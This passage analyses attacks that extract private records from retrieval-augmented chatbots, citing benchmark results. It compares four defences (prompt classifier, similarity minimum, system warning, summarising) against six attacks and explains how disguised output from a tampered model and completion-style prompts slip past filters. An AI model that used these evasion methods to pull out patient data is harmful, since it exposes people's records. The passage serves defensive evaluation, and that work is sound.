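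Attackers can also disguise an output so that filters looking for familiar wording miss it, while they can still recover the facts. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when a deliberately tampered model disguised its output, three detection methods, including CanaryRAG, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary chatbot user can't tamper with the model's training, but an operator that downloads a model from an unknown supplier may be exposed. For ordinary prompts, the operator should at least test whether the filter still recognises known field values after translation or a change of format.

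### Query limits and monitoring across a session

A message limit mainly slows bulk extraction. At 50 messages a day, the 1,500 attempts that Xie and colleagues allowed would take a month. The limit would not stop an employee who needs only one message to complete a neighbour's letter.

Monitoring a whole session can reveal attacks that look harmless one message at a time. One reply may contain a patient's birthday, the next her diagnosis and a third her medication. A filter that checks each reply separately could miss this, particularly if it acts only when a single reply contains several matching fields, so the software should keep a cumulative record of what each user has received about each patient.

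Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If each harmless message has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least $k$ false alarms in $W$ messages is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{W} \binom{W}{i} p^i (1-p)^{W-i}$$

At their highest measured false-alarm rate, 0.15%, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 0.05% chance of triggering three or more false alarms. If the real rate were 5%, the chance would be 88%. Raising the threshold from three alarms to ten would lower that to about 3%, but an attacker could then trigger nine alarms without being blocked.

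The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely if a normal part of someone's job causes them. A doctor who asks for ten discharge letters a day may trigger the same alarm every time, while a colleague who looks up one patient never reaches the threshold.

The retrieval log is more useful for detecting extraction than a count of suspicious prompts. When the chatbot retrieves the record of a patient whom the employee using it is not treating, the software can raise an alert and hold the reply until someone has checked it, however the prompt is worded. Looking for repeated or similar prompts is less reliable because attacks in the 2026 benchmark retrieved a wider range of records when their queries differed more from one another.

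### Four defences against six attacks

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested defences at several stages under the same conditions. Its four English-language data stores contained medical dialogues, Enron emails, text from the Harry Potter books and Pokémon descriptions. The defences were a prompt classifier, a minimum similarity for retrieved text, a warning in the system instructions, and an instruction to summarise only the parts of the retrieved text that the answer needs.

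The classifier blocked most prompts from five of the attacks but was ineffective against IKEA. All five used the same command to repeat the retrieved text, so together they are closer to one test of the classifier than five independent tests.

The similarity minimum gave the strongest protection overall, mainly because many attacks used queries that had little in common with the stored text. The table shows the share of retrieved passages that were new and relevant to the attack, averaged over the four stores. DGEA and the random-target attack build their queries from vectors in the embedding space. IKEA and CopyBreak, an attack closely related to RAG-Thief, write their queries as natural sentences.

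| Attack | No defence | With a similarity minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random targets | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

IKEA's figure rose, but the attack may not have retrieved more records. The measure divides new passages by all retrieved passages, so it can also rise when the defence removes repeats.

On the medical store, queries from CopyBreak and IKEA typically had similarity scores of about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for DGEA and random targets. Raising the minimum similarity score to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but ordinary searches also lost many useful results. The opening of a real record would probably score well above most of these queries, since it shares the record's wording.

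Summarising reduced copying. It lowered one attack's score for reproduced wording from 100 to 4.17 in a Vietnamese medical store, but only from 60.71 to 36.08 in a Chinese one. A good summary for a discharge letter would still include the diagnosis, because the letter needs it.

IKEA avoided most of the defences but extracted far less text word for word. With no defence active, its wording scores were 0.23 in the Chinese store and 1.98 in the Vietnamese one. Because such scores miss reworded facts, an operator testing these defences should also count disclosed fields.

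None of the six attacks was completion-style. A completion-style prompt would be worded as naturally as IKEA's and, if the attacker knows how the record begins, would resemble the stored text even more closely. The classifier and the similarity minimum would then have little to detect, and the summary would keep the details that the letter requires.
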